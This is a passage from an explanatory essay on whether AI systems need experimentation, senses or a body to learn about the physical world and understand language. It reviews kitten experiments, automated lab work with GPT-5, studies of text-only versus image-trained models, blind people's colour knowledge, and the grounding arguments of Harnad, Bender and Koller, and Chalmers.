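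The two results involve different kinds of knowledge. An agent can achieve every possible goal in one stable environment without knowing which of two things that change at the same moment causes the other. Once somebody starts tampering with them, the agent needs to know which is the cause. A chatbot or robot that succeeds at many familiar tasks may therefore be unable to tell model A from model B.

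Both results concern what the agent's behaviour contains, however it was trained, so neither requires the agent to have acquired its knowledge by acting. Richens and colleagues add that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. Combined with the causal hierarchy theorem, though, the results imply that an agent that copes with a wide range of interventions must have got its causal knowledge from its own experiments, from somebody else's, or from correct assumptions built in at the start.

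### The kittens in the carousel

Some psychologists have argued that other people's actions are no substitute for one's own. Their most famous evidence is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the apparatus round, while the other rode in it and could not walk but saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

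Each step the active kitten took was a small intervention, because the kitten could compare its own movement with the change in what it saw. The passive kitten saw similar images but had not caused the movement. Held and Hein concluded that an animal's own movement is crucial to developing visual skills.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which Held's group let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. This counts against the idea that passive kittens are simply reluctant to walk, because each kitten had both walked and been carried.

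Other researchers struggled to replicate the carousel result. One team suspected that the passive kittens had been paying less attention, so they gave kittens that could not walk toy cars to watch as they raced round a track. These kittens learned to judge depth, while others raised with similar exposure to light but less to hold their attention did not. Bermejo and colleagues point out that even the kittens watching the cars could move their heads, so they were not entirely passive. Studies of people wearing prisms that shift their view have also produced conflicting results. Held found that people adapted when they moved themselves but not when an experimenter moved them, while some later studies found adaptation with no movement at all.

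By the 1970s, most researchers in the debate thought that self-produced movement helps but is not essential. That also seems the fairest reading of the kitten experiments. Walking gave the kittens useful information and perhaps a reason to pay attention, but the toy-car results suggest that kittens can learn about depth without walking.

Most robots and other embodied AI systems learn more like the passive kitten. According to Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, people select most of these systems' training data, and the systems usually interact with their surroundings only later and for much less time. Animals act on their surroundings from the start, and humans add language to what they have already learned by acting. Pezzulo and colleagues think AI developers should borrow from this approach, though their evidence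 is mainly about how brains work and does not show that a different order of training would fail.

### When an AI chooses the experiments

Records of past experiments don't cover new questions. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn a good enough model in advance has to learn while it acts, and that the speed at which it interacts with the environment then limits how fast it learns. Automated laboratories illustrate this limit.

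In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which the language model GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make a protein. The technique, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins in a liquid that contains the protein-making machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 chose which mixtures to test, and software checked that the laboratory could make them. Ginkgo's robots then combined the ingredients, instruments measured how much protein each mixture produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. People set the goal, handled the reagents and improved the laboratory procedures.

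The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the companies reported a cost about 40% below the previous best. They tried only one protein, so the recipes may not work as well for others. But the results were new information about the world, which GPT-5 could not have obtained just by reasoning longer about its training data.

GPT-5 had only five chances to change its plans in response to results, because the experiment ran for six rounds. The laboratory made up for this by testing about 6,000 mixtures per round, but the results from one mixture could not guide the design of others in the same round. A faster model could have shortened the time between rounds, but the reactions take hours, and the robots still have to prepare and measure every plate.

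## How much about the physical world can be learned from text alone?

People who write about the physical world have usually seen, touched or measured the things they describe, so a language model can learn about those things from text. How much it can learn depends on what people write down and how well the model extracts it. Researchers have studied this mainly by comparing models with people and by checking what improves when a model also learns from images.

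### Comparing models' ratings with people's

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 English words that people had already rated. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants, and covered 18 dimensions of meaning:

- Seven involve no particular sense, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture.
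- Six ask how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell, or sensations inside the body.
- Five ask how much they experience it by moving the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth, torso, or head.

The models received almost the same instructions as the people. At first the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked them instead how much human beings experience each word.

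As a benchmark, the researchers measured how well pairs of people agreed, using the rank correlation between their ratings. This is 1 if two people put the words in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. They then compared each run of a model with individual people in the same way. A model counted as matching people on a dimension if there was no evidence that it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

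| Model | Learned from | General dimensions matched (of 7) | Senses matched (of 6) | Movements matched (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

A model can agree with people as well as they agree with one another without fully reproducing their shared view, because individual ratings are noisy. If everyone's ratings combine a shared view with personal quirks, and any two people correlate at r = 0.25, a model that reproduced the shared view exactly would correlate with each person at √r = 0.5. This may be why GPT-4 agreed with individuals about touch, sight and the use of the hands slightly more than they agreed with one another. The researchers had only 105 pairs of people for each sense, compared with 22,730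 for each general dimension, and a small sample makes a real shortfall harder to detect. The models still fell short much more often on the senses, so the gap is probably real.

A second test examined which words the ratings place close together. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance also count. OpenAI's two models organised words by the senses almost as well as by the general dimensions, but did much worse on movement. Google's two did badly on both the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in words, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

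#### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. To see whether this mattered, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each dimension correlates with vision in the human ratings, from 0.69 for how easy a word is to picture to 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 in dimensions that correlated more strongly with vision. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini.

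That fits the idea that images help, but the models in each pair differ in many other ways, most of which the companies do not disclose. Gemini did not match people on any of the senses, even sight, although it was trained on images and video. Xu and colleagues also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4. They say this supports their main conclusion, because DeepSeek-V3 is also weak on the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so its result also suggests that better training on text can produce much of the improvement they link to images.

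The four main models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The task is also narrow. A model could rate "hammer" correctly for the use of hands and still be unable to work out whether a hammer fits in a drawer.

### Which visual abilities come from text?

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred language models on different mixtures of text to test how the text affected what the models could later do with pictures. They connected each model to a vision encoder, a network that had already learned to turn images into lists of numbers, and trained the combined system on a million captioned images and 3.5 million instructions, about two million of which involved images. This second stage was the same for every model in the main comparisons, so differences in how well the finished systems answered questions about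 pictures came from the text.

Text that involves reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and scientific papers, kept improving the results until it made up about 75% of the mixture. Text about visible things, including their colours, shapes and positions, was essential in small amounts, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

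Han and colleagues argue that reading computer code helps a model answer questions about pictures because tasks such as counting objects or solving a visual puzzle take reasoning, which a model can learn from text and then apply to images. The benefit was nearly the same with three different vision encoders, which supports this explanation. They also suggest, more tentatively, that code and images have similar structures, such as parts nested within wholes.

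Recognising what is in a picture and reading charts depended much more on images. Performance on these tasks varied with the encoder and fell most when the researchers removed examples of perception from the image training. Ordinary web pages were the most useful kind of text, particularly for spotting small and medium-sized objects, perhaps because they mention so many different things. No specialised kind of text helped consistently.

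The effects of changing the text were modest. In the search for the best mixture, average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%. When the researchers trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each, the one with more reasoning text scored 38.6% on visual questions and the other 37.3%. They also had another AI model judge how well smaller models explained their answers. As the share of code rose from nothing to 100%, the proportion of sound explanations rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%. Some visual test questions can also be partly answered without the picture, so a model that reasons better may just be better at guessing.

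Other studies also find visual knowledge in models that have never processed an image. Han and colleagues cite work in which language models wrote programs that drew scenes, and vision systems trained on those drawings then worked on real photographs. In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) added a component for handling two-dimensional shapes to a small text-only model and trained it on 2,840 nouns, each labelled with one of about 50 outlines. The model could then produce suitable outlines for nouns outside that set, including "umbrella" and "croissant". The labels taught it what the outlines were, but its knowledge that a croissant is crescent-shaped had to come from text.

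### Spatial questions without pictures

Keeping track of a room while walking through it is harder than knowing the shape of a croissant. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 3,892 text-only spatial questions. They turned images of streets, rooms, floor plans and working robots into written descriptions, often with distances and angles, and asked, for example, what someone would see from another position. An AI model and then human experts removed questions that gave away the answer or left out information needed to answer them.

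People scored 74.4%, and random guessing would score 27.3%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, but its results varied widely by task. It scored 92.8% at working out how an observer or object had moved, better than people, who scored 83.0%. At counting objects across a panorama, it scored 38.9% and people scored 73.4%. On questions about how hands and objects interact, it scored 27.8%, barely better than guessing, while people scored 71.5%. Strangely, Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model, scored 51.8% on the same questions, so a lack of images can't explain Gemini's low score.

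The test also included several text-only models and their counterparts trained on images. All of them received only text:

| Text-only model | Its score | Score of its counterpart trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.81% | 35.54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.57% | 45.45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.91% | 42.10% |

Chance could easily produce a gap of about one percentage point with this many questions, so the first difference means little. The other two are probably real. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports a similar advantage on the narrower task of following a described viewpoint as it rotates.

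The paired models differ in more than their exposure to images. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) explains that developers usually build a vision-language model by connecting a language model to a vision encoder and training it further on questions about pictures. The vision-language model in each pair has therefore had more training overall, including on many written questions and answers about where things are, and some of its advantage could come from that text.

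In some models, reasoning before answering made a bigger difference than images. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B, which is text-only, improved from 34.7% to 42.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 37.1% to 43.7%. One of the other models got slightly worse. The models that improved had evidently not been using information they already had.

#### Conflicting results on images

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on images helps models with a task where the benefit should be obvious. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, shuffled the order of the lines, and asked models to count each shape. The shapes are easy to count in the finished picture but hard to count from a list of coordinates. Given only the code, models trained on images did no better than the text-only models they came from, and their internal states contained no more information about the picture. The image-trained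 models improved when the researchers trained them to predict, from the code, the internal states that the picture would have produced. Their ordinary training had evidently taught them to use pictures they were given, but not to visualise a picture from code.

In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B also did no better on spatial puzzles than the text-only Qwen3-32B when both received text. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from about 10% to 2.8% when it also received pictures of the puzzles.

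On the other side, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found that some models rely on what they learned from images even when they are answering questions in text. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model. The researchers averaged these lists for text and for images, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, v, of length one. They then removed some or all of that direction while the model worked:

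h ← h − α(h·v)v

Here h·v measures how far h points along v, and setting α = 1 removes that component completely. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, the change cut accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Removing random directions had no comparable effect.

The same method gave different results for two families of text-only models. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar model without the image training, lowered its accuracy at following directions by only 2 points, so image training seems to have created most of Chameleon's reliance on that direction. But text-only Qwen models already depended on a corresponding direction for spatial tasks, and image training strengthened it, so text alone can produce some of the same internal mechanisms.

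The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. *More Than Seeing* (2026), which studies models trained on text and images together from the start, found that images helped with spatial questions posed in text. The gains lasted best on finding locations, navigation and planning, and were less consistent on geometry and on everyday knowledge of how physical things behave. The shape-counting task is pure geometry, so these results would suggest little benefit from images.

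*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of images more cleanly, by giving two copies of a model the same scientific PDFs in different forms. One copy trained on extracted text and the other on images of the pages, then both received the same final training. On a set of graduate-level science questions posed in text, Llama 3.1 scored 47.1% after training on page images and 43.9% after training on extracted text. Qwen 3.5 scored 79.3% and 76.2% respectively. The advantage of page images was greatest for material full of diagrams, equations and tables. Ordinary text extraction therefore loses useful information, though some of that loss comes from garbled equations and tables, which a better conversion could preserve as text.

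### Do text models and image models converge?

If text and images both carry information about the same world, models that learn from them might represent it in similar ways. Early tests of this idea used individual words, and Singh and colleagues describe two from 2021. Ilharco and colleagues found that they could partly translate a language model's representations of concrete nouns into those of a vision model. Abdou and colleagues compared representations of colour words with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. A model that has never seen colours can do well on such a comparison if people's use of the words reflects how the colours are related. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick extended this research to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

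In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats text and images as different shadows of the same world.

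*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains how Huh and colleagues measured convergence. They took 1,024 pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and recorded each model's internal representations. For each picture they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption the ten that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

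score = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k

Vᵢ and Lᵢ are the two lists of neighbours for item i, k is the length of each list, and n is the number of items. A score of 1 means that the two lists always contain the same neighbours. Random lists would score about 10/1,023, or 1%. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also scored higher.

The most damaging criticism is that this trend becomes much weaker with more pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* repeated the test with about a million items instead of 1,024. In a small collection, a puffin's nearest neighbours may just be whatever other birds are there, so two models can agree if both can recognise a bird. A collection of a million may include hundreds of seabirds, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions. The original result may therefore be evidence that capable language models share a vision model's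 broad categories, but little evidence that they share its finer ones.

Another objection, raised in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), is that large models can look more alike than they are because they represent each item with longer lists of numbers and have more layers to compare. The paper corrected for this by calculating how similar the models would appear if the inputs were paired at random. After the correction, measures of the overall arrangement of items mostly stopped rising with model size, while agreement on near neighbours still rose. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. The dispute over the overall arrangement is not settled, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that some of the upward trend survives the correction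 if the data is prepared as Huh and colleagues prepared it.

Even if a text model and an image model converged completely, they would share only the information that text and images both carry. Their agreement would not be evidence that either had learned how heavy a suitcase feels.

### What people born blind know about appearance

Blind people also learn many visual facts from language, including facts about colour, and psychologists have studied this knowledge since at least the 1980s. The philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind could not understand colour. Sean Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes several studies that found blind people's judgements of which colours are similar often correlate well with sighted people's, though they vary more from person to person.

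In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colours of fruit, clothes, vehicles and other things. Sighted people agreed with each other more than blind people did about what colour each thing commonly is. But the two groups were equally good at judging how likely two examples chosen at random are to be the same colour. Both knew that two bananas or two fire engines probably match and that two pairs of trousers may not. They also gave similar reasons, such as that nature determines the colour of fruit and people's needs or tastes determine the colour of manufactured things.

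Blind participants could reason well about colour even when they got a colour wrong. Most sighted participants explained that polar bears are white for camouflage in the snow, while some blind participants said the bears are black to absorb heat. Polar bears do have black skin under their fur.

Knowledge of animals' appearance has larger gaps. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people judged how similar words were in meaning. The squared correlation between the groups was 0.87 for verbs involving the mouth, but only 0.47 for mammals and 0.37 for birds. Blind people also agreed less with each other about birds, with an average correlation between individuals of 0.19, compared with 0.44 among sighted people.

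*Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* summarises an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which both blind and sighted people knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. The paper also describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables. When asked to sort the foods into groups, however, the blind participants did not use colour.

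Touch makes up for some missing visual experience. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people acted out words in gestures and listed the features of the things the words named. Blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but the groups did not differ for objects they could pick up. Blind people also listed fewer perceptual features for animals, the category where the two groups differed most.

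These results show that language can teach people a great deal about a sense they have never had, whether or not such knowledge amounts to understanding colour. They are an imperfect guide to language models, though, because blind people can also touch, hear, move around and ask questions when something is unclear. A model that learns only from text can do none of these. It should still learn the sizes of bears and cows easily, because reference works list them. It is harder to learn facts that people rarely write down because they have no need to, such as how they shift their weight when a ladder starts to wobble.

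## Does understanding require senses or a body?

A language model can state that polar bears are white and that a wobbling ladder is dangerous. Some philosophers and AI researchers say it still doesn't understand "bear" or "ladder", because it has never had contact with either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" over whether such systems understand what they read and write.

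People disagree about whether AI systems understand partly because "understand" has more than one meaning. In *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a set of debate slides, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding. He suggests that the language models of the time may have shown the behaviour without the experience, and that asking whether they "really" understood eventually becomes a question about what the word means. But much of the dispute is about a separate question, whether a system's words refer to anything for the system itself or only for the people who read them.

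### The dictionary with no way out

Imagine trying to learn Chinese with nothing but a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters, which lead to others. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because they know what the world contains. Someone learning a first language this way would go round in circles for ever, and Harnad thought a computer program was in much the same position. His argument has four steps:

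1. A traditional computer program handles symbols purely by their shape, according to rules.
2. Its rules and definitions connect symbols only with other symbols.
3. People can interpret the symbols, but that meaning is in the people's heads, as the meaning of a book is in its readers' heads.
4. So the symbols can mean something to the system itself only if some of them connect to the world by a route that isn't just more symbols.

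Step 3 draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese uses a rule book to answer strings of Chinese characters with other strings, and his replies would satisfy a Chinese speaker. He does everything a computer running the same rules would do, without understanding the characters.

Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A system first stores copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, which lets it compare one horse with another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from donkeys and other things it might confuse with them, and applies the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has learned "stripes" in the same way, the description "a horse with stripes" connects the word "zebra" to the world through those simpler words, so the system can recognise the first zebra it encounters.

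Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and even suggested using them to learn the features. Language models are neural networks, but Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the same difficulty arises for the lists of numbers inside a network. They also argue that language models can overcome it, partly through the human feedback the models receive in later training.

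Harnad disagrees. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with GPT-4, he distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from sensing things and acting on them, from indirect grounding, which comes from verbal descriptions. A description can ground a new word only for someone who has already grounded the words in the description. Grounding therefore has to start directly, and a chatbot with no direct grounding cannot get indirect grounding either. Harnad compares the chatbot to a dictionary, whose words are "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote it. He admits he is surprised by how much the chatbot can do without grounding.

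Harnad tells GPT-4 that it lacks grounding "completely, not partially", which is hard to reconcile with his 1990 paper. GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, and a model that learns to name horses in photographs has acquired the kind of feature detector he called for in that paper. By his stricter 2025 standard, a system must learn by trial and error what to do with things, and the proper test is a robot whose speech and actions nobody can tell from a person's. The dictionary example supports the need for some connection to things outside language, but showing that this connection requires a body takes a further argument.

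### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied similar reasoning to language models. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the land taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts B off and answers A in B's place.

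Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea without knowing what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language, such as the things a speaker wants to talk about.
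2. The octopus receives only the expressions.
3. The expressions alone do not determine what they are about.
4. So the octopus cannot learn meaning, however clever it is, and neither can a system that learns from text alone.

Bender and Koller also predicted that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" (quoted in Chalmers 2023, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*). They intended the bear as such a test. They sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but they learned from a large share of everything people have written, while the octopus overheard only two people. In Mollo and Millière's version, A and B never notice the deception. Better chatbots therefore can't refute the argument, but no conversation could test it either, so it depends entirely on the four steps.

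*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) questions step 1. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference (the thing it stands for) from its sense (the way it presents that thing). "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. The octopus lacks meaning if meaning is only reference, but if sense is also a kind of meaning, a model's internal representations may carry some meaning.

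Philosophers and scientists have also challenged step 3. A map represents a city partly because the relations between its marks match those between the streets, and a model's internal states might represent the world in the same way. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus thought experiment is most convincing to people who assume that only causal or informational links can make a state represent something. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that researchers can translate a language model's representations of words into a vision model's representations of pictures.

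This only partly solves the octopus's problem. Researchers normally work out the translation from matched pairs of words and pictures, so somebody would have to show the octopus a few labelled objects. After that, it might recognise a coconut it had only read about, which would suggest the messages had taught it something about coconuts.

Henrique Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, dispute the idea behind step 2 that text is merely a set of patterns. They argue that writers put their knowledge of the world into text, and that people can know about a subject without direct contact with it, because existing knowledge can serve as evidence for more. For example, people know a lot about Cleopatra, though nobody alive has met her. Harnad would answer that readers of her biography have already met other people and seen boats and snakes. Both sides accept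 that text carries information about the world, but they disagree about whether a reader that has never sensed anything can know what the text is about.

### Thinking without ever having sensed anything

Chalmers reduces the case against language models to three lines:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Thought requires senses.
3. So language models lack thought.

He argues against line 2, which he takes to mean that anything that thinks must be able to sense, or must have been able to earlier. He defines senses broadly to make this claim as easy as possible to defend. A capacity counts as a sense if it involves input from outside, rich sensory experience or picture-like representation, and awareness of one's own body also counts.

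To refute line 2, Chalmers needs only one possible exception, which he calls a pure thinker: a being that thinks but has never been able to sense, or even to form mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something similar, a man created floating in the air who could not see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. This man has senses that he isn't using, however, so Chalmers considers an AI system that begins by thinking only about arithmetic and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He says that such a thinker is conceivable, and therefore possible unless something rules it out. He considers several objections:

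- All concepts might be partly sensory. That is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and the evidence from people suggests that abstract subjects such as mathematics do not depend on sensory representations. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of sensory theories of human concepts, allows that an AI might have other kinds.
- All thought might depend on the thinker's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks like water, and argued that its inhabitants' word "water" would refer to that liquid. This makes a good case that thinking about water requires some connection to water. It doesn't show that thinking about the number two requires a connection to anything.
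- All thinking might involve tools such as notebooks. Chalmers himself helped develop the theory that some thinking does, but his argument for it assumes that other thinking takes place entirely in the head.
- All thinking might be partly a bodily process or a movement. Chalmers accepts that some may be. Arithmetic may require mental actions, but he doubts that it requires moving a body.

A pure thinker would still have a very limited mental life. Chalmers also considers one that can receive and produce language but has no other senses, which is his closest parallel to a language model. The table compares the two:

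| Subject of thought | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | Yes | Yes, and it can learn results from others |
| Its own existence and thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| The existence of other thinkers, or a cause of its thoughts | Yes, as a hypothesis | Yes, with other people's testimony as evidence |
| Physical laws | Only as laws relating unnamed quantities | It can also learn from others which laws hold |
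| Barack Obama, or water | Only through a description that happens to fit | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| "That person over there" | No | Only if someone else has picked the person out |
| Red, pain or loudness | Partly at best | Partly, by relying on people who know them |
| Walking or riding a bicycle | Theory at best, no practical grasp | More facts, but still no practical grasp |

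A pure thinker could probably understand space only partly. It could master the mathematics, but Chalmers is inclined to think that part of our ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it.

Language restores so much because it has its own causal connection to the world. The name "Obama" reached the thinker through a chain of speakers that began with people who had met Obama, and most people refer to Cleopatra through the same kind of chain. Chalmers considers what Harnad calls parasitism to be one of the normal ways that words come to refer.

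The chain doesn't pass on everything. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Casey Kennington writes that he often asks his students what "red" means, and they can recognise the colour but not define it. He concludes that people learn the word by experiencing red things. Chalmers compares his thinker to Mary, who in a thought experiment knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room.

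### From conceivable to possible

Chalmers's case is weakest where he infers that a pure thinker is possible because we can conceive of one. People in 1700 could conceive of water without hydrogen because nobody knew what water was made of, but chemists later discovered that water without hydrogen is impossible. Thinking might also require something undiscovered that depends on the senses. Chalmers accepts this and calls his arguments "far from conclusive", but says that no current theory offers a convincing candidate. How strongly that supports his case depends on how well scientists understand thinking, since nobody in 1700 had a good candidate for the ingredients of water either.

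Chalmers has a fallback argument about a machine that judges and draws conclusions as a thinker would but lacks the hidden ingredient of thought. He jokingly calls what it does "schminking", and argues that the machine would be on a par with people who think. This seems right for the question of what an AI can find out or accomplish.

A follower of Harnad could object earlier, to the description of what people are conceiving. It's easy to imagine a machine that prints a proof about prime numbers. To imagine that it is thinking about numbers, and not just shuffling marks that people read as numbers, is to assume the very point in dispute. But for arithmetic there is a good reply. In his dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad says that the grounding problem does not affect words such as "if", which have rules of use but nothing to point to. Logicians can state that there are exactly two things of some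 kind F using only words like these:

∃x∃y (Fx ∧ Fy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

"Exactly two things are F" means that some x and some y are both F, they are different, and anything that is F is one of them. F can be any kind of thing. If logical words need no grounding, then "two" may not need any, although "horse" still does.

It is harder to defend the claim that a pure thinker can have thoughts about the outside world. Its physics consists of claims that some unnamed quantities stand in certain relations. The mathematician Max Newman criticised a similar idea in 1928, pointing out that a claim that specifies only a pattern of relations is true of any collection with enough members, so it contains almost no information. Chalmers's thinker avoids this problem if it understands "cause" as more than a pattern of relations. Chalmers sees no essential role for the senses in that concept,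 but a being that has never acted on anything could not have learned it from its own experiments.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that pure thinkers could exist. Chalmers thinks a person born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. A critic could therefore drop the claim that all thought requires senses and argue instead that current kinds of neural networks need them to develop thought. Experiments on what models learn from text are better evidence about this second claim than any thought experiment. Chalmers does not claim that language models think, and he leaves aside arguments that thought requires consciousness, an intention to communicate, or biology.

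Line 1 of the case against language models is also doubtful. A multimodal model receives a photograph as numbers, and it would also receive a written list of the colour at every point in the photograph as numbers. If the model handles both in almost the same way, it is unclear why only the photograph should give it the concept of red. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans towards saying that a text-only model reading such a list would be doing a kind of sensing.

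### Grounding without a body

Marcus Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a middle position. By grounding they mean a consistent, causal connection between symbols and things outside the symbols. They compare five published definitions of intelligence and conclude that a system is intelligent if it has four properties:

- Motivation requires grounding, because nothing in a set of symbols makes one situation better than another.
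- Prediction does not, since language models already predict text extremely well.
- Understanding cause and effect requires acting in surroundings that follow consistent rules, but the surroundings can be digital.
- Learning from experience requires feedback about which results are better, and programs that taught themselves chess and Go got theirs without a body.

Three of the four properties require grounding and none requires a body, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires only grounding. They illustrate this with an imaginary AI agent that must earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. The agent looks for paid work such as fixing code, builds small software products, and tracks which methods earn the most. A human helper transfers money and gets the agent past websites that block bots, but the agent comes up with every idea.

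Ma and Narayanan seem to use "grounding" in two senses. They rely on Harnad's problem to show that grounding matters, but on a weaker notion to show that it doesn't require a body. In the weaker sense, a Go program has grounding because it learns which moves are good from the results of games, and so does any other system that gets feedback from a consistent environment. Their conclusion then follows, but this requirement rules out very little. Such feedback also doesn't connect the program to anything outside Go, so it couldn't help the octopus with coconuts. Harnad means a connection between words and physical things through the system's own senses and actions. The Go program has no grounding in that sense, and Ma and Narayanan need another argument that a digital agent could get it.

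They also say their argument works whether or not text alone can provide grounding. But if text can provide it, a chatbot that has never acted on anything may already have grounding, and the real requirement in their argument is interaction. Even that requirement may be too strong for learning about cause and effect, because a system can learn a great deal about causes by reading about other people's experiments.

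Another weakness is that the agent has no hands and relies on a human helper to act for it. The example therefore shows only that an agent can succeed without its own body when people with bodies cooperate. It also depends on abundant computation and energy, an assumption stated in a footnote. These simplifications are reasonable in an argument about intelligence, but they leave out what would make the agent dependent on people.

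Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably become intelligent first through embodiment, because a sufficiently rich digital world is hard to build. They also accept that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, but they deny that intelligence requires such intuition.

### The world as its own best model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks went much further around 1990. AI researchers at the time usually had a robot build an internal description of its surroundings, use it to plan, and then move. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should keep sensing it instead of consulting a description that may be wrong.

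Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third drove it towards distant places. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory at MIT, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. Instead, the arm started to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers.

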